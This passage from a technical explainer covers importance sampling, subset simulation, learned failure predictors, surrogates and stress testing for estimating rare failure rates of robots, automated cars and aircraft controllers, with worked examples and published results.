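At the first level, the tester draws 1,000 starts from the nominal distribution, runs them, and sets γ₁ at the danger score that the worst 100 reach. The next factor requires starts from the nominal distribution with danger scores of at least γ₁, and the tester has only 100 of those. The tester generates more with Markov chain Monte Carlo, making a small random change to one of the 100 and running a trial from the result. If the danger score is still at least γ₁, the tester accepts the new start with probability min(1, p(new)/p(old)), which keeps unlikely starts from being overrepresented. If the new start scores lower or is rejected, the tester counts the old start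 again. Repeating this from each of the 100 gives 1,000 starts at or above γ₁. The worst 100 of those set γ₂, and so on.

Each level after the first reuses 100 trials and runs 900 new ones. Estimating a failure probability of one in a million therefore takes 1,000 + 5 × 900 = 5,500 trials. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 180 times as many to produce one failure on average.

The estimate from 5,500 trials is rough. If all the samples were independent, the squared relative error of each of the six factors would be 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000), or 0.009. These squared errors would add up to 0.054, a relative error of about 23%. But the samples at the last five levels are correlated, because each new start is a small change from an old one and some are exact repeats. Suppose this correlation makes 1,000 samples only as informative as 333 independent ones at each of those levels. The squared errors then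 add up to 0.009 + 5 × 0.027 = 0.144, a relative error of 38%. A tester who applies the formula for independent samples would still report 23%. A safer check is to repeat the whole procedure several times and measure how much the answers vary.

The number of trials needed grows slowly as failures get rarer. A one-in-a-trillion failure needs twelve levels, compared with six for a one-in-a-million failure, and about twice as many trials per level for the same error. The total is roughly 22,000 trials, which is about four times as many, whereas plain Monte Carlo would need a million times as many.

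These methods assume that starts with higher danger scores are closer to the starts that fail. Suppose the tester scores a walking robot by its largest tilt, but the real danger is a battery that cuts out without any wobble beforehand. Each level will then move the starts towards steep slopes and strong pushes, and away from weak batteries. The cross-entropy method has the same problem. Uncontrolled randomness also causes errors, because a start may be selected because of one unlucky run. If the tester can set the disturbances in the simulator, it is better to include them in x, so that repeating a start repeats the outcome.

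### When a trial returns only pass or fail

If the drone's trials returned only "crashed" or "did not crash", all 1,000 trials in the first round would very probably tie, leaving no worst tenth to keep. Neither method could progress until some trials happened to crash. Uesato and colleagues gave this reason for not trying the cross-entropy method or subset simulation on their humanoid. They thought that fitting a proposal to the humanoid's rare falls would have taken far more trials than training it did.

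In 2018, Uesato and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind used failures from weaker versions of the same agent. An agent fails far more often early in its training than at the end, and its developers already have the records. The researchers used these records to train a failure predictor, a neural network that took the initial conditions x and a description θ of the agent's version and returned the probability of failure. The description contained the stage of training and, for the humanoid, how much random noise the training procedure was adding to the agent's actions.

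To see why this can work, suppose the failure probability factorises as f(x, θ) = g(x) h(θ), where g is the difficulty of the start and h the weakness of the version. A version that fails 100 times as often as the final one gives 100 times as many examples for learning g. The final version fails too rarely to give an accurate estimate of its h, but an error in h matters little because it multiplies every prediction by the same constant. This changes neither the ranking of the starts nor the proposal, which is normalised to integrate to 1.

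In the study's first task, an agent drove a car around a track in a racing simulator, and any collision with a wall counted as a failure. The initial conditions were twelve numbers describing the track's shape. In the second task, a humanoid with 21 joint movements started from a given pose and failed if its head dropped below 0.7 metres. The failure predictor for driving was a small network trained on the last 150,000 training trials. Failures were scarcer for the humanoid, so its predictor compared each new pose with the 32 most similar poses from the last 200,000 training trials. If none of them was close, the predicted probability of failure moved towards one half, which gave unfamiliar poses a high risk score.

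The program searched for a failure by drawing many starts from the nominal distribution (1,000 for driving and 10,000 for the humanoid), running a trial only from the start with the highest predicted risk, and repeating this until a trial failed. It estimated the failure probability by accepting each nominal draw with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk, which gives the p√f proposal with the predicted risk in place of f.

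| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Median trials to a first failure, plain Monte Carlo | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Median trials to a first failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Trials for an estimate within a factor of three, plain Monte Carlo | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Trials for an estimate within a factor of three, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The medians are over five agents for each task. The estimates had to fall within a factor of three of the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. Finding the first humanoid failure took 77 hours of computing time on average by random search and 6 minutes with the predictor, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

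Sampling with the predictor reduces the number of trials needed much more for search than for estimation. The reduction factors for search and estimation are about 3,100 and 34 for the humanoid, and 198 and 14 for driving. A search can stop at the first failure, so it can use the single worst kind of start and ignore the rest. An estimate has to cover every kind of failure in reasonable proportion, including those that the predictor scores low. Someone who needed the method in practice would not have the true failure rates to check this coverage against. Uesato and colleagues had them because they also ran 5 million plain trials for driving and 20 million for the humanoid.

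A simpler method, rerunning the starts that had caused failures in training, most recent first, did less well. It needed a median of 10,000 trials to find a humanoid failure. For one of the five humanoids it found none, and the experimenters had to use random search instead. That agent had learned to handle the poses from which it had fallen in training, but it still fell from others.

The study also compared 50 humanoid policies, saved at even intervals during training, to find the most reliable. By the end of the plain test, 36 of the 50 had never failed, so the tester could only have picked one of them at random. Using estimates based on the predictor, the tester could pick a policy that was more than three times as reliable. The choice mattered because reliability did not rise steadily during training, and the last policy was not the best.

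The method assumes that weaker agents fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. If training removes all the early faults and leaves the final agent with a new one, the predictor's training data will contain no example of it. The estimate stays unbiased as long as every prediction is above zero, but most tests of a practical size will miss the new fault and underestimate the failure rate. Uesato and colleagues suggested running a plain test alongside and using its estimate if it finds several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but it adds no protection when failures are too rare for the plain test to find.

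Another objection to the comparison is that the study treated both tasks as pass or fail and did not run the older methods on graded danger scores, which both tasks could have provided. The humanoid failed when its head dropped below a set height, so the lowest head height in each trial could have been its score. The car's score could have been its distance from the wall. The study found a large gain over plain Monte Carlo, but it did not test how much of that gain subset simulation would have achieved without any training records. The predictor has a clearer advantage where no such score exists, and robot tests in 2026 still use learned risk scores.

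### Choosing the next trial with a surrogate

If each trial takes hours, even 5,500 may be too many. A surrogate is a fast model that the tester fits to the trials run so far and uses to predict the danger score of any other start. Unlike the failure predictor, it learns from the system under test, which requires a graded result. The tester can query it millions of times with very little computation, and run real trials only where its predictions are both uncertain and important.

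Those places lie mostly near the estimated failure boundary, where the predicted danger score is close to γ, because a small error in the surrogate there can misclassify a trial that a much larger error would not affect farther away. *Proposal-Guided Greedy Surrogate Refinement for PDE-Driven High-Dimensional Rare-Event Estimation* (Gao and Karniadakis, 2026) combines this rule with the cross-entropy method. In its standard set-up, each round draws 10,000 candidates from the current proposal and ranks them by closeness to the predicted boundary and by distance from earlier trials, so that the choices don't cluster. The method runs real trials for 70 of them, refits the surrogate, and then uses the surrogate's scores to refit the proposal.

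One test used a diffusion equation with 100 uncertain inputs and a failure probability of 1.39 in 10,000. The method gave an estimate of 1.35 in 10,000 with an average of 220 real runs, while a similar cross-entropy method without a surrogate needed 4,100 runs for similar accuracy. The choice of runs accounted for much of the difference, since the estimate was 22% too low when the 70 candidates were picked at random. On a heat equation with 100 inputs, random picking gave an estimate 63% too low, while the full method had an error of about 1%.

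The figure of 220 runs is too low for a tester who estimates the failure probability only once. Gao and Karniadakis trained the first surrogate on 512 runs and, in their count, divided those runs across 50 repetitions of the experiment. A single estimate needs all 512, which brings the total to about 720, still less than a fifth of 4,100. Gao and Karniadakis also set the number of bell-shaped components in the proposal to the number of dominant failure modes in each example, which a tester of a new system wouldn't know.

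Their results also show that a surrogate can have low uncertainty and meet its stopping criterion while still being wrong. For comparison, they ran an older method based on Kriging (also called Gaussian-process regression), which returns an uncertainty with each prediction. After 220 runs of the diffusion problem, the method met its usual stopping criterion but wrongly predicted no failures.

Gaussian processes do much better with fewer inputs. Renganathan and Booth (2026), in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, use one to compute the probability π(x) that each start fails, given the trials so far. They draw the next trials from a proposal roughly proportional to p(x)π(x), mixed with a share of nominal draws that begins at up to 30% and slowly shrinks. The same trials improve the Gaussian process and count towards the estimate, whereas older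 methods used separate trials for each. For a metal shaft with five uncertain inputs and a failure probability of 4.7 in a million, the estimate was close after fewer than 100 runs. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 21 million runs for a relative error of 10%.

So few runs can be enough because the estimate has two parts. Write F(x) = 1 if a real trial from x fails, and F̂(x) = 1 if the surrogate predicts that it will. Then

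F(x) = F̂(x) + [F(x) − F̂(x)].

The program estimates the average of the first term from very many surrogate predictions. It estimates the average of the bracket from the real trials, to correct for the surrogate's mistakes. When the surrogate is accurate, the bracket is nearly always zero, so the estimate of its average has little variance.

But the bracket can also be zero in every trial because none landed where the surrogate is wrong. The correction is then zero, and the estimate leaves out any failure region the surrogate missed. Renganathan and Booth prove that the nominal draws will eventually reach every region, but in a test of 100 runs, at most about 30 would be nominal draws, and these would almost certainly miss a region with a probability of one in a million. In practice, finding such regions depends on the surrogate's own uncertainty and the smoothness of the problem. On a smooth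 function of two inputs with four failure regions, the five starting points missed three of the regions, but the program had found all four after 45 runs. Renganathan and Booth tested problems with two to five inputs, and they warn that the approach scales poorly to many inputs and may struggle when the danger score jumps.

### Steering a long run

So far, each proposal has covered a fixed list of inputs. A simulated aircraft that meets six random disturbances at each of 200 steps has 1,200 inputs, and fitting one distribution to 1,200 numbers that depend on one another is very hard. It is easier to choose each disturbance during the simulation, based on the system's current state.

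An inverted pendulum is a rod that a motor keeps upright while random pushes disturb it. To make the rod fall, the tester should push it the way it is already leaning. A proposal that ignores the state has to use the same distribution of pushes whichever way the rod leans. If that distribution favours left, it will almost never produce a fall to the right. If it favours neither direction, most of the pushes will cancel out.

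Delecki and colleagues use a small neural network that takes the current state and returns the mean and spread of the next disturbance. The weight of a run is the product of one ratio per step, as in the example with 25 gusts. To train the network, the program keeps a set of simulated runs. In each round, it generates new runs with the current network and accepts or rejects each one as a replacement for an old run, based on how dangerous the new run is and how likely it is in real operation. It then fits the network to the updated set. Almost every early run is safe, so a strict rule would reject nearly all of them. The program instead replaces the jump from "safe" to "failed" with a steep but smooth curve, so that a near miss scores as more dangerous than a run that stays far from failure. The estimate uses all the new runs from every round.

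In 2022, Corso and colleagues trained proposals that depend on the state, using techniques from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Delecki and colleagues compared their own method with Corso's, plain Monte Carlo, and a cross-entropy method that ignores the state. They ran each method ten times on each of four simulated systems, with 50,000 trials per run. The table gives the average size of the error as a percentage of the failure probability.

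| System | Failures per 100,000 trials | Plain Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy | Reinforcement learning | Delecki and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2.0 | 81% | 53% | 47% | 6% |
| Car approaching a pedestrian | 5.9 | 28% | 22% | 41% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.2 | 54% | 26% | 91% | 18% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 6.6 | 74% | 113% | 94% | 9% |

The new method had the smallest error on all four systems, but the smallest errors are too small to be reliable because the reference failure rates are themselves estimates. Delecki and colleagues estimated each rate from 10 million plain trials. For the pendulum, that means about 196 failures and a relative error of about 7% in the reference rate.

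On the pendulum, the cross-entropy method's proposal pushed in only one direction, and its estimates were about half the true failure rate. This is what one would expect from missing one of two equally likely failure modes. The estimates also agreed closely with one another, so repeating the test would not have given any reason to suspect an error.

A good proposal can also show how a system fails, which an engineer can act on more easily than a failure rate. The F-16's safety system first rolls the wings level and then pulls up. The trained network increased the error in the measured roll angle just before the pull-up, which delayed it until the aircraft hit the ground.

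The method requires a simulator in which the tester can set the disturbances at every step, and a danger score for the whole run. The network returns a single bell curve for each state. One curve is enough if the dangerous disturbance depends on which way the system is already leaning, but it would fit poorly if two opposite disturbances were equally dangerous from the same state. Corso and colleagues addressed this by training several proposals and weighting the runs against their mixture.

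### Following the gradient

Some simulators can also return the gradient of the danger score, which is the direction in which a small change in the initial conditions would raise the score fastest. In subset simulation, the tester changes the initial conditions at random and discards the changes that lower the score too far. With a gradient, the tester can choose changes so that most of them raise the score.

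Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2020), build on this. Like subset simulation, their method passes through a series of distributions between the nominal distribution and the failures. But it replaces the hard thresholds with a penalty that grows with the distance from failure:

ρₖ(x) = p(x) exp(−βₖ max(0, γ − s(x))).

When βₖ is zero, this is the nominal distribution. As βₖ grows, safe starts become rarer, and in the limit only failures remain. The penalty has a slope almost everywhere that the program can follow, whereas a hard threshold treats every start below it the same. The program moves the samples by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats each one as a ball rolling over a landscape.

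To get a probability out of this, the program needs the total size of each ρₖ, written Zₖ. These totals play the part of the one-in-ten factors in subset simulation. The ratio of two neighbouring totals is

Zₖ/Zₖ₋₁ = Eₖ₋₁[√(ρₖ/ρₖ₋₁)] / Eₖ[√(ρₖ₋₁/ρₖ)],

where Eₖ means an average over samples from stage k. Both averages contain the integral of √(ρₖ₋₁ρₖ), divided by Zₖ₋₁ in one case and by Zₖ in the other, so the integral cancels and leaves the ratio. The product of these ratios, multiplied by the share of failures in the last stage, is the estimate of r. This is bridge sampling, and it works best when neighbouring distributions overlap.

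The word "neural" refers to the neural network used to increase the overlap. At each stage, the program trains a normalizing flow, a network that maps a complicated distribution onto a bell curve and can be run backwards. Once the program has mapped two neighbouring distributions to nearly the same bell curve, they overlap almost completely. Because the map is reversible, the program can correct exactly for the map's distortion.

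Sinha and colleagues prove that the squared relative error is at most 2KD/N when there are many samples and they have had time to spread out. K is the number of stages, N is the number of samples, and D measures the overlap between neighbouring distributions, with a value of 1 when they coincide. If each stage makes failure about ten times as likely, a failure probability of one in a million takes six stages, and 1,200 × D samples are enough for a relative error of 10%. Each sample has to move several times per stage, and each move requires at least one simulator run. With D at 1.5 and ten moves per stage, the total is over 100,000 runs, compared with 100 million for plain Monte Carlo. Sinha and colleagues report better results than competing methods in applications including rocket design and a comparison of two learned navigation systems.

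The gradient is the hardest requirement to meet. Sinha and colleagues note that many simulators can compute one, and that a surrogate can provide it for the others. But a pass-or-fail result has a gradient of zero nearly everywhere, and contacts or a controller's on-off decisions can make the danger score jump. The gradient just before a jump doesn't indicate that the jump is there.

Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025) apply the same kind of mapping without gradients of the simulator in *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*. They train a normalizing flow on the outcomes of ordinary simulated trials, which maps those outcomes to a space where they form a bell curve. They then run the cross-entropy method, or a sequential method similar to subset simulation, in that space. They tested this on a wheeled robot, a racing car in a corner, and an F-16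 pulling out of a dive. The ordinary versions of both methods underestimated the failure probability by 91% to 100%. In the mapped space, the estimates were about 50% too high for the robot, 5% too low for the car, and 61% to 66% too low for the F-16.

That is a clear improvement on very poor results, but it doesn't show that the method reduces the number of trials needed. The failure probabilities were between 0.4% and 0.7%, which plain Monte Carlo can easily estimate. Kruse and colleagues trained the F-16's flow on a million trials, and counting the failures among those would have given the rate with a relative error of about 1.5%. A trained flow can be reused when the tester changes the definition of failure, so the idea may help with failures too rare to appear among the stored trials, but the experiments did not test that case.

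### What each method needs, and where it breaks

Testers can't rank these methods from the published figures, because each study used its own systems, budgets and standards of accuracy. They can still rule out most of the methods by checking what the simulator returns and which inputs can be set.

| Method | What the tester must have | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy method | A danger score, and a family of distributions that can fit the failure region | Several failure modes under one bell curve; a refitted spread that is too narrow |
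| Subset simulation | A danger score, and the ability to run trials from slightly altered starts | A score that doesn't rise on the way to failure; strongly correlated samples |
| Failure predictor | Records of weaker versions of the same agent | A final agent that fails in new ways |
| Surrogate | A smooth danger score; for Gaussian processes, few inputs | Many inputs; jumps in the score; failure regions that no real trial has touched |
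| State-dependent proposal | Control of the disturbances at every step, and a danger score for the run | Opposite disturbances that are equally dangerous from the same state |
| Neural bridge sampling | A danger score with a gradient | Jumps in the score; samples that move too slowly between failure modes |

If the tester of controller B knows only whether the robot survived, the only usable method in the table is the failure predictor, which will work if earlier versions of B also broke on slick floors with weak batteries. If the tester can log the strain on the robot's joints, and the strain rises before the robot breaks, subset simulation becomes possible without any records from training. If B has no weaker versions and breaks without any sign of strain, none of these methods will work, and the tester has to rely on plain Monte Carlo or on an engineer who already suspects the floor and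 the battery.

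## How should severity change what is sampled?

The methods described so far record 1 for a failure and 0 for anything else, so a robot that scratches a parcel counts the same as one that injures a bystander. A proposal tuned to these values will mainly produce the most common failures, which are often the mildest.

Suppose a delivery robot has a minor failure in 1 trial in 100, with a loss of 1, and a severe failure in 1 trial in a million, with a loss of 100,000. The expected loss per trial is

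0.01 × 1 + 0.000001 × 100,000 = 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.11.

Severe failures account for about 91% of the expected loss, but only about one failure in 10,000 is severe. A sample of 1,000 failures drawn in their natural proportions contains 0.1 severe ones on average, and about 90% of such samples contain none.

The ideal pass-or-fail proposal, which draws only starts that fail, produces exactly this kind of sample. It gives the failure probability with no error but estimates the expected loss poorly. Every trial has a weight of about 0.01, so a thousand minor failures give an estimated loss of 0.01, which is eleven times too low, with an apparent standard error of zero. If one of the thousand is severe, the estimate jumps to about 1.01, which is nine times too high. The tester would need about 830,000 trials for a relative error of 10%. Plain Monte Carlo would need 83 million, so the proposal does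 help, but not much considering that every trial it draws is a failure.

The standard search methods ignore severity too. Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the failure probability. In all three, failure means breaking a specification, and this robot's most likely failure is almost certainly minor.

On the road, severe failures often seem to have different causes from minor ones, so finding minor failures may not lead a tester to severe ones. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026), a study of crashes involving automated driving systems, associates minor injuries with moving traffic in ordinary city streets, especially around pedestrians and cyclists. It associates more serious injuries with speed and the type of road. A tester who keeps adding busy crossings to the sample may therefore learn little about fast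 roads.

### Sampling in proportion to loss

To estimate the expected loss μ, the tester replaces the 0 or 1 in the importance sampling estimator with the loss L in each trial:

μ̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) Lᵢ.

The estimate is unbiased for the same reason as before. Write M(x) for the mean of L² over trials that start from x. The variance is then

Var(μ̂) = (1/n) [∫ p(x)² M(x)/q(x) dx − μ²].

Only the integral depends on q, and the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument as for pass-or-fail outcomes shows that it is smallest, at (∫ p√M dx)², when

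q*(x) is proportional to p(x) √M(x),

which is the general rule from Chen and Choe. If the start settles the loss, √M(x) is just L(x), and the best proposal is p(x)L(x)/μ.

For the delivery robot, p × L adds up to 0.01 over the minor failures and 0.1 over the severe ones, so about 91% of the trials go to severe failures. A minor failure then has a weight of 0.11 and a loss of 1, while a severe failure has a weight of 0.0000011 and a loss of 100,000. The weighted loss is 0.11 in both cases, so any single trial gives the right answer.

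When the outcome from a given start is random, the share of trials that should go to the severe starts rises. Suppose the severe failure can happen only from one start in 10,000, and happens from there one time in a hundred. The mean loss at such a start is 1,000, but the root of the mean squared loss is 10,000. The best proposal puts 99% of its trials at these starts and needs about 8,300 trials for a relative error of 10%. A proposal based on the mean loss puts 91% there and needs about 9,000, so a tester who can predict only the mean loss needs few extra trials in this case.

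The tester has to estimate M(x), which Chen and Choe do in two stages. They run some pilot trials, fit a regression of the squared loss on the starting conditions, draw the remaining trials from the resulting proposal, and use both sets of trials in the final estimate. If the regression has the right form, the best pilot size grows as the two-thirds power of the total number of trials, so when the total is eight times as large, the pilot should be four times as large. But a pilot of 500 ordinary trials of the delivery robot would contain about five minor failures and almost certainly no severe one. The second stage would then concentrate on starting conditions that lead to minor failures such as scratched parcels. The pilot therefore needs its own proposal, based on a guess about which starting conditions lead to severe failures.

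### The average of the worst trials

Some testers care less about the expected loss than about how bad a bad day is. They can choose a fraction α of trials and average the loss over the worst α. People in finance call this tail average the conditional value at risk. Its formula is

C = v + (1/α) E[max(0, L − v)],

where v, the value at risk, is the smallest loss that at most a fraction α of trials exceed.

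For the worst 1% of the delivery robot's trials, the value at risk v is 1, because failures make up 1.0001% of all trials. The tail average is 1 + 100 × 0.000001 × 99,999, or about 11. The value at risk would still be 1 if a severe failure caused a loss of a billion, which is a good reason not to use it alone.

| Worst fraction of trials | Value at risk | Tail average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0 | 1.1 |
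| 1 in 100 | 1 | 11 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 101 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 1,001 |

In the first two rows, the tail average is the expected loss divided by α, because nearly all the losses fall within the chosen fraction. Both measures would therefore rank two such robots the same way. The tail average adds information when α is smaller than the failure probability, or when ordinary trials also have losses, such as delays.

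Importance sampling estimates the tail average in two steps. First, the tester sorts the weighted trials from the worst loss down and adds up their weights, each divided by n, until the total reaches α. The loss of the trial that brings the total to α is the estimate of v. The tail average is then estimated as v + (1/(nα)) Σ wᵢ max(0, Lᵢ − v). If v were known and the starting conditions fully determined the loss, the best proposal would be proportional to p × max(0, L − v). For the delivery robot, that proposal would draw only severe failures. The tester can't estimate v from such a sample, so a practical proposal also has to cover the losses around v.

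Deo and Murthy (2021), in *Efficient Black-Box Importance Sampling for VaR and CVaR Estimation*, build a proposal without knowing how the loss function works inside. They draw inputs x from the nominal distribution and stretch them into more extreme inputs z, multiplying the largest component by the most. They run the trial from z and give it the weight

w = [p(z)/p(x)] × J(x),

where J corrects for how far the stretching spreads the samples apart. If a single delay has an exponential distribution with mean 1 and the stretch doubles it, a delay of 5 becomes a delay of 10 with a weight of 2e⁻⁵, or about 0.013. The idea behind the method is that the inputs that cause extreme losses often look like enlarged copies of the inputs that cause moderately large ones, and ordinary samples contain plenty of those.

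One test used a portfolio with ten uncertain inputs. With 1,000 samples, the relative error of the tail average stayed at 3% to 4% as α fell from about 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 10 million. Without importance sampling, reaching an error of 3% took about 200,000 samples even when α was about 1 in 3,000. In another test, the loss was a neural network's prediction of the area of forest fires. The method had an error of 4% to 6% with 517 samples, while plain sampling needed about 7,000 to reach 4% for the worst 1%.

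These are large savings, but the method assumes that the loss grows roughly as a power of the inputs when they all grow together, and that large losses come from large inputs. The delivery robot could easily violate both assumptions. If its minor failures come from rough pavements and its severe one comes from a child stepping out from behind a van, sampling rougher pavements will not find the severe failure.

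### A separate test for each class

Instead of adding losses together, the tester can sort failures into severity classes and give each class its own definition, highest acceptable rate and trial budget. For the delivery robot, estimating the failure rate with a relative error of 10% takes about 10,000 plain trials for the minor class and 100 million for the severe class. With a proposal for severe failures as good as the one for the drone's gusts, the severe class would need about 500 trials.

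Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, tested a simulated automated car in this way. In each trial, a human driver cuts in front of the car. The researchers modelled the cut-ins on more than 170,000 real ones from Michigan in which the gap was closing, and described each by the other driver's speed, the gap, and the time to collision. They then estimated the rates of three events:

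- **Conflict:** the car enters a zone in the lane next to the other vehicle, which reaches from 4 feet in front of that vehicle's bumper to 30 feet behind its rear bumper.
- **Crash:** the gap falls to zero.
- **Injury:** someone in the automated car suffers a moderate to fatal injury.

Zhao and colleagues ran the cross-entropy method separately for conflicts and crashes and got two very different proposal distributions. The one for conflicts made small gaps more common and barely changed the time to collision. The one for crashes mainly changed the time to collision and barely changed the gaps, because the car's emergency braking responds to the time to collision. A tester who tuned the proposal to conflicts in order to find crashes would therefore have biased the wrong variable.

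| Event | Miles needed, ordinary driving | Miles needed, biased trials | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 45,300 | 16.4 | 2,770 |
| Crash | 47.1 million | 4,020 | 11,700 |
| Injury | 47.0 million | 2,530 | 18,600 |

The stopping rule was an error of at most 20% at 80% confidence, which implies about a thousand conflicts for every crash. Much of the speed-up comes from simulating only the cut-ins and skipping the miles of driving between them, which accounts for a factor of about 170 for conflicts. Importance sampling accounts for the other factor of 16, since the biased test of conflicts took 364 trials and the plain one took 5,900. Dividing the speed-up for crashes in the same way gives importance sampling a factor of roughly 70. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers* (2016) also reports a much larger speed-up for crashes and injuries than for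 conflicts.

Estimating the injury rate took no more ordinary driving than estimating the crash rate, because Zhao and colleagues calculated the probability of injury from the impact speed in each crash and averaged those probabilities instead of counting injuries. This removes one source of noise. If one crash in twenty caused an injury, counting injuries would have taken about twenty times as many crashes. They also reused the crash proposal for injuries instead of fitting a third one. By the p√M rule, a proposal made for injuries would have favoured fast impacts more strongly.

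The study set no acceptable rates, but aviation guidance does, at least in words. *AC 25.1309-1*, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration on aircraft systems, requires major failures to be "remote", hazardous ones "extremely remote" and catastrophic ones "extremely improbable". The training company Sassofia (2023) explains "extremely improbable" as so unlikely that nobody expects it during the operational life of all aircraft of one type. For drones, ASTM's industry standard *F3442/F3442M-23* (2023) sets separate safety targets for keeping a wide distance from other aircraft and for avoiding near mid-air collisions.

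### Adding losses up or keeping them apart

The main argument for expected loss is that it allows trade-offs between severe and minor failures. Suppose the limit for severe failures is 1 in a million. Robot C has 0.9 severe failures per million trials and a minor failure in 5% of them. Robot D has 1.1 severe failures per million and a minor failure in 0.01%. With separate limits, D fails however rare its minor failures are. With the losses above, C's expected loss is 0.14 and D's is 0.11, so D is better by this measure. A tester who thinks that no number of scratched parcels can make up for an injured person will still prefer separate limits.

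Expected loss also depends on figures that people can reasonably dispute. If a severe failure counts as a loss of 10,000 instead of 100,000, its share of the delivery robot's expected loss falls from 91% to 50%. Uesato and colleagues describe a company that decides one at-fault accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. That judgement alone sets the highest acceptable accident rate at 1 in 100 million miles, and a company that chose 10 million miles could accept ten times as many accidents. Published scales can have much smaller gaps between severities. *EPSM* (2025), a metric for the perception systems of automated cars, scores a probable fatal collision between 0.8 and 1 and a probable serious injury between 0.2 and 0.8, so a death counts at most five times as much as a serious injury. The scale is meant to grade perception errors, and a tester who used it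 as the loss in the sampling rule would sample rare fatal collisions very little.

Heavy-tailed losses make the mean loss hard to estimate. Suppose losses from severe failures follow a power law, with the probability of exceeding a loss s falling as s^(−1.1). The mean is then eleven times the smallest severe loss, and two-thirds of it comes from the worst 1% of severe failures. If the exponent is 1.2 instead, the mean is only six times the smallest severe loss, and it takes roughly 500 severe failures to tell the two exponents apart. With an exponent of 1 or less, the mean is infinite. The tail average is hard to estimate for the same reasons. Deo and Murthy point out in *Achieving Efficiency in Black-box Simulation of Distribution Tails with Self-structuring Importance Samplers* (2021) that most older importance sampling methods stop working when the inputs themselves have heavy tails, and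 they warn that adaptive methods such as cross-entropy can systematically underestimate tail probabilities.

A limit on the rate of severe failures avoids this instability, because the rate is defined however large the losses are. But somebody has to decide where "severe" begins, and an event just short of that line isn't counted as severe. Testers can make the cutoff less abrupt by grading events within a class. *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control* (2021) counts near mid-air collisions separately from losses of safe distance, and scores the latter by how deep and how long the intrusion was. An intrusion that scores below 2 is harmless and momentary, and one that scores above 10 is significant. The limits also involve a value judgement, since a regulator who tolerates 10,000 minor failures for each severe one has at least roughly compared how bad they are.

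The choice matters less for sampling than for the final decision, because the importance weights don't depend on the losses. If the tester records the class of every failure, the same trials give a rate for each class and an expected loss under any set of loss figures. With the ideal proposal for the delivery robot, 1,000 trials give a relative error of 1% for the severe rate and 10% for the minor rate. If the operator later decides that a severe failure should count as a loss of only 100, the expected loss can be recalculated without new trials. Its relative error rises to about 10%, because nearly all of the loss now comes from minor failures and only about 90 of the trials produced them.

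## What do stress cases show, and what do they not show?

Stress cases are trials that a tester sets up because they look likely to end badly. They can show an engineer how the delivery robot could injure someone. One simulated injury, with a record of the conditions that led to it, is enough to start work on a repair, even if the injury rate is unknown.

Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks: finding any failure, which they call falsification; finding the most likely failure, meaning the failing conditions with the highest density under the nominal distribution; and estimating the failure probability. Stress cases serve the first two. For the drone that crashes in gusts above 4.5, a crash in a gust of 12 is enough for falsification, though the chance of a gust at least that strong is about 2 in 10³³. The most likely failure is a crash in a gust barely above 4.5, and the failure probability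 is 3.4 in a million.

### Drawing difficult starts

The simplest stress test widens the dispersions, the random variations the tester applies to each input. If real gusts have a standard deviation of 1, the tester draws them with a standard deviation of 2, which makes strong gusts much more common. The tester doesn't need a theory about which inputs cause failures, but half of the strong gusts will come from the harmless side.

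Stratified draws give the tester more control. The tester divides the range of an input into bands and runs a fixed number of trials in each, so extreme conditions get as many trials as ordinary ones. Suppose the bands are gusts below 3, from 3 to 4, from 4 to 5, and above 5. With a thousand trials in each, the tester would see about 1,100 crashes, roughly 1,000 of them in the top band.

Some testers set every input to its lowest or highest permitted value and try the combinations. The full list soon becomes too long, since ten inputs have 1,024 combinations and thirty have more than a billion. For ten inputs, though, six well-chosen combinations are enough to cover every pairing of limits for any two inputs. At least one of the six would give controller B both a slick floor and a weak battery. B fails under those conditions only one time in a hundred, so the tester would have to run each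 combination about 300 times for a 95% chance of seeing the robot break. That makes 1,800 trials, compared with 300,000 for plain Monte Carlo. The method misses failures in the middle of a range, such as a gait that shakes the robot only at one moderate speed.

A program can also search for failures by using the danger score of each trial to choose the next one. If the tester writes the safety rule in a formal language, the program can calculate a safety margin directly. For example, the rule might be that two aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. Either separation is enough for safety, so the margin at any moment is the larger of the two amounts by which the separations exceed these limits. The margin for the whole run is the smallest margin at any moment. Aircraft 5,000 feet apart at the same height have a margin of 4,500 feet, which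 comes entirely from the horizontal distance. Corso and colleagues warn that variables with large values can dominate the margin in this way.

Ordinary optimisers can then minimise the margin. Simulated annealing, for example, randomly changes the disturbances and keeps any change that shrinks the margin. It sometimes also keeps a change that increases the margin, which helps it escape local minima. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026) gives the results of this year's competition between falsification tools.

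### Adaptive stress testing

Forcing a failure is often too easy. As Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, point out, an oncoming car can always swerve into our lane at the last moment. Their method looks for the most likely failure instead. A learning algorithm chooses the disturbances during a run and loses points for implausible ones. It works like this:

1. The program resets the simulator to a fixed starting state.
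2. At each time step, the algorithm chooses a disturbance, such as a gust, a pilot's command or a pedestrian's next movement.
3. The simulator advances by one step and returns the probability density of that disturbance, whether the system has failed, and how close it came.
4. The algorithm receives the logarithm of the density as its reward for the step.
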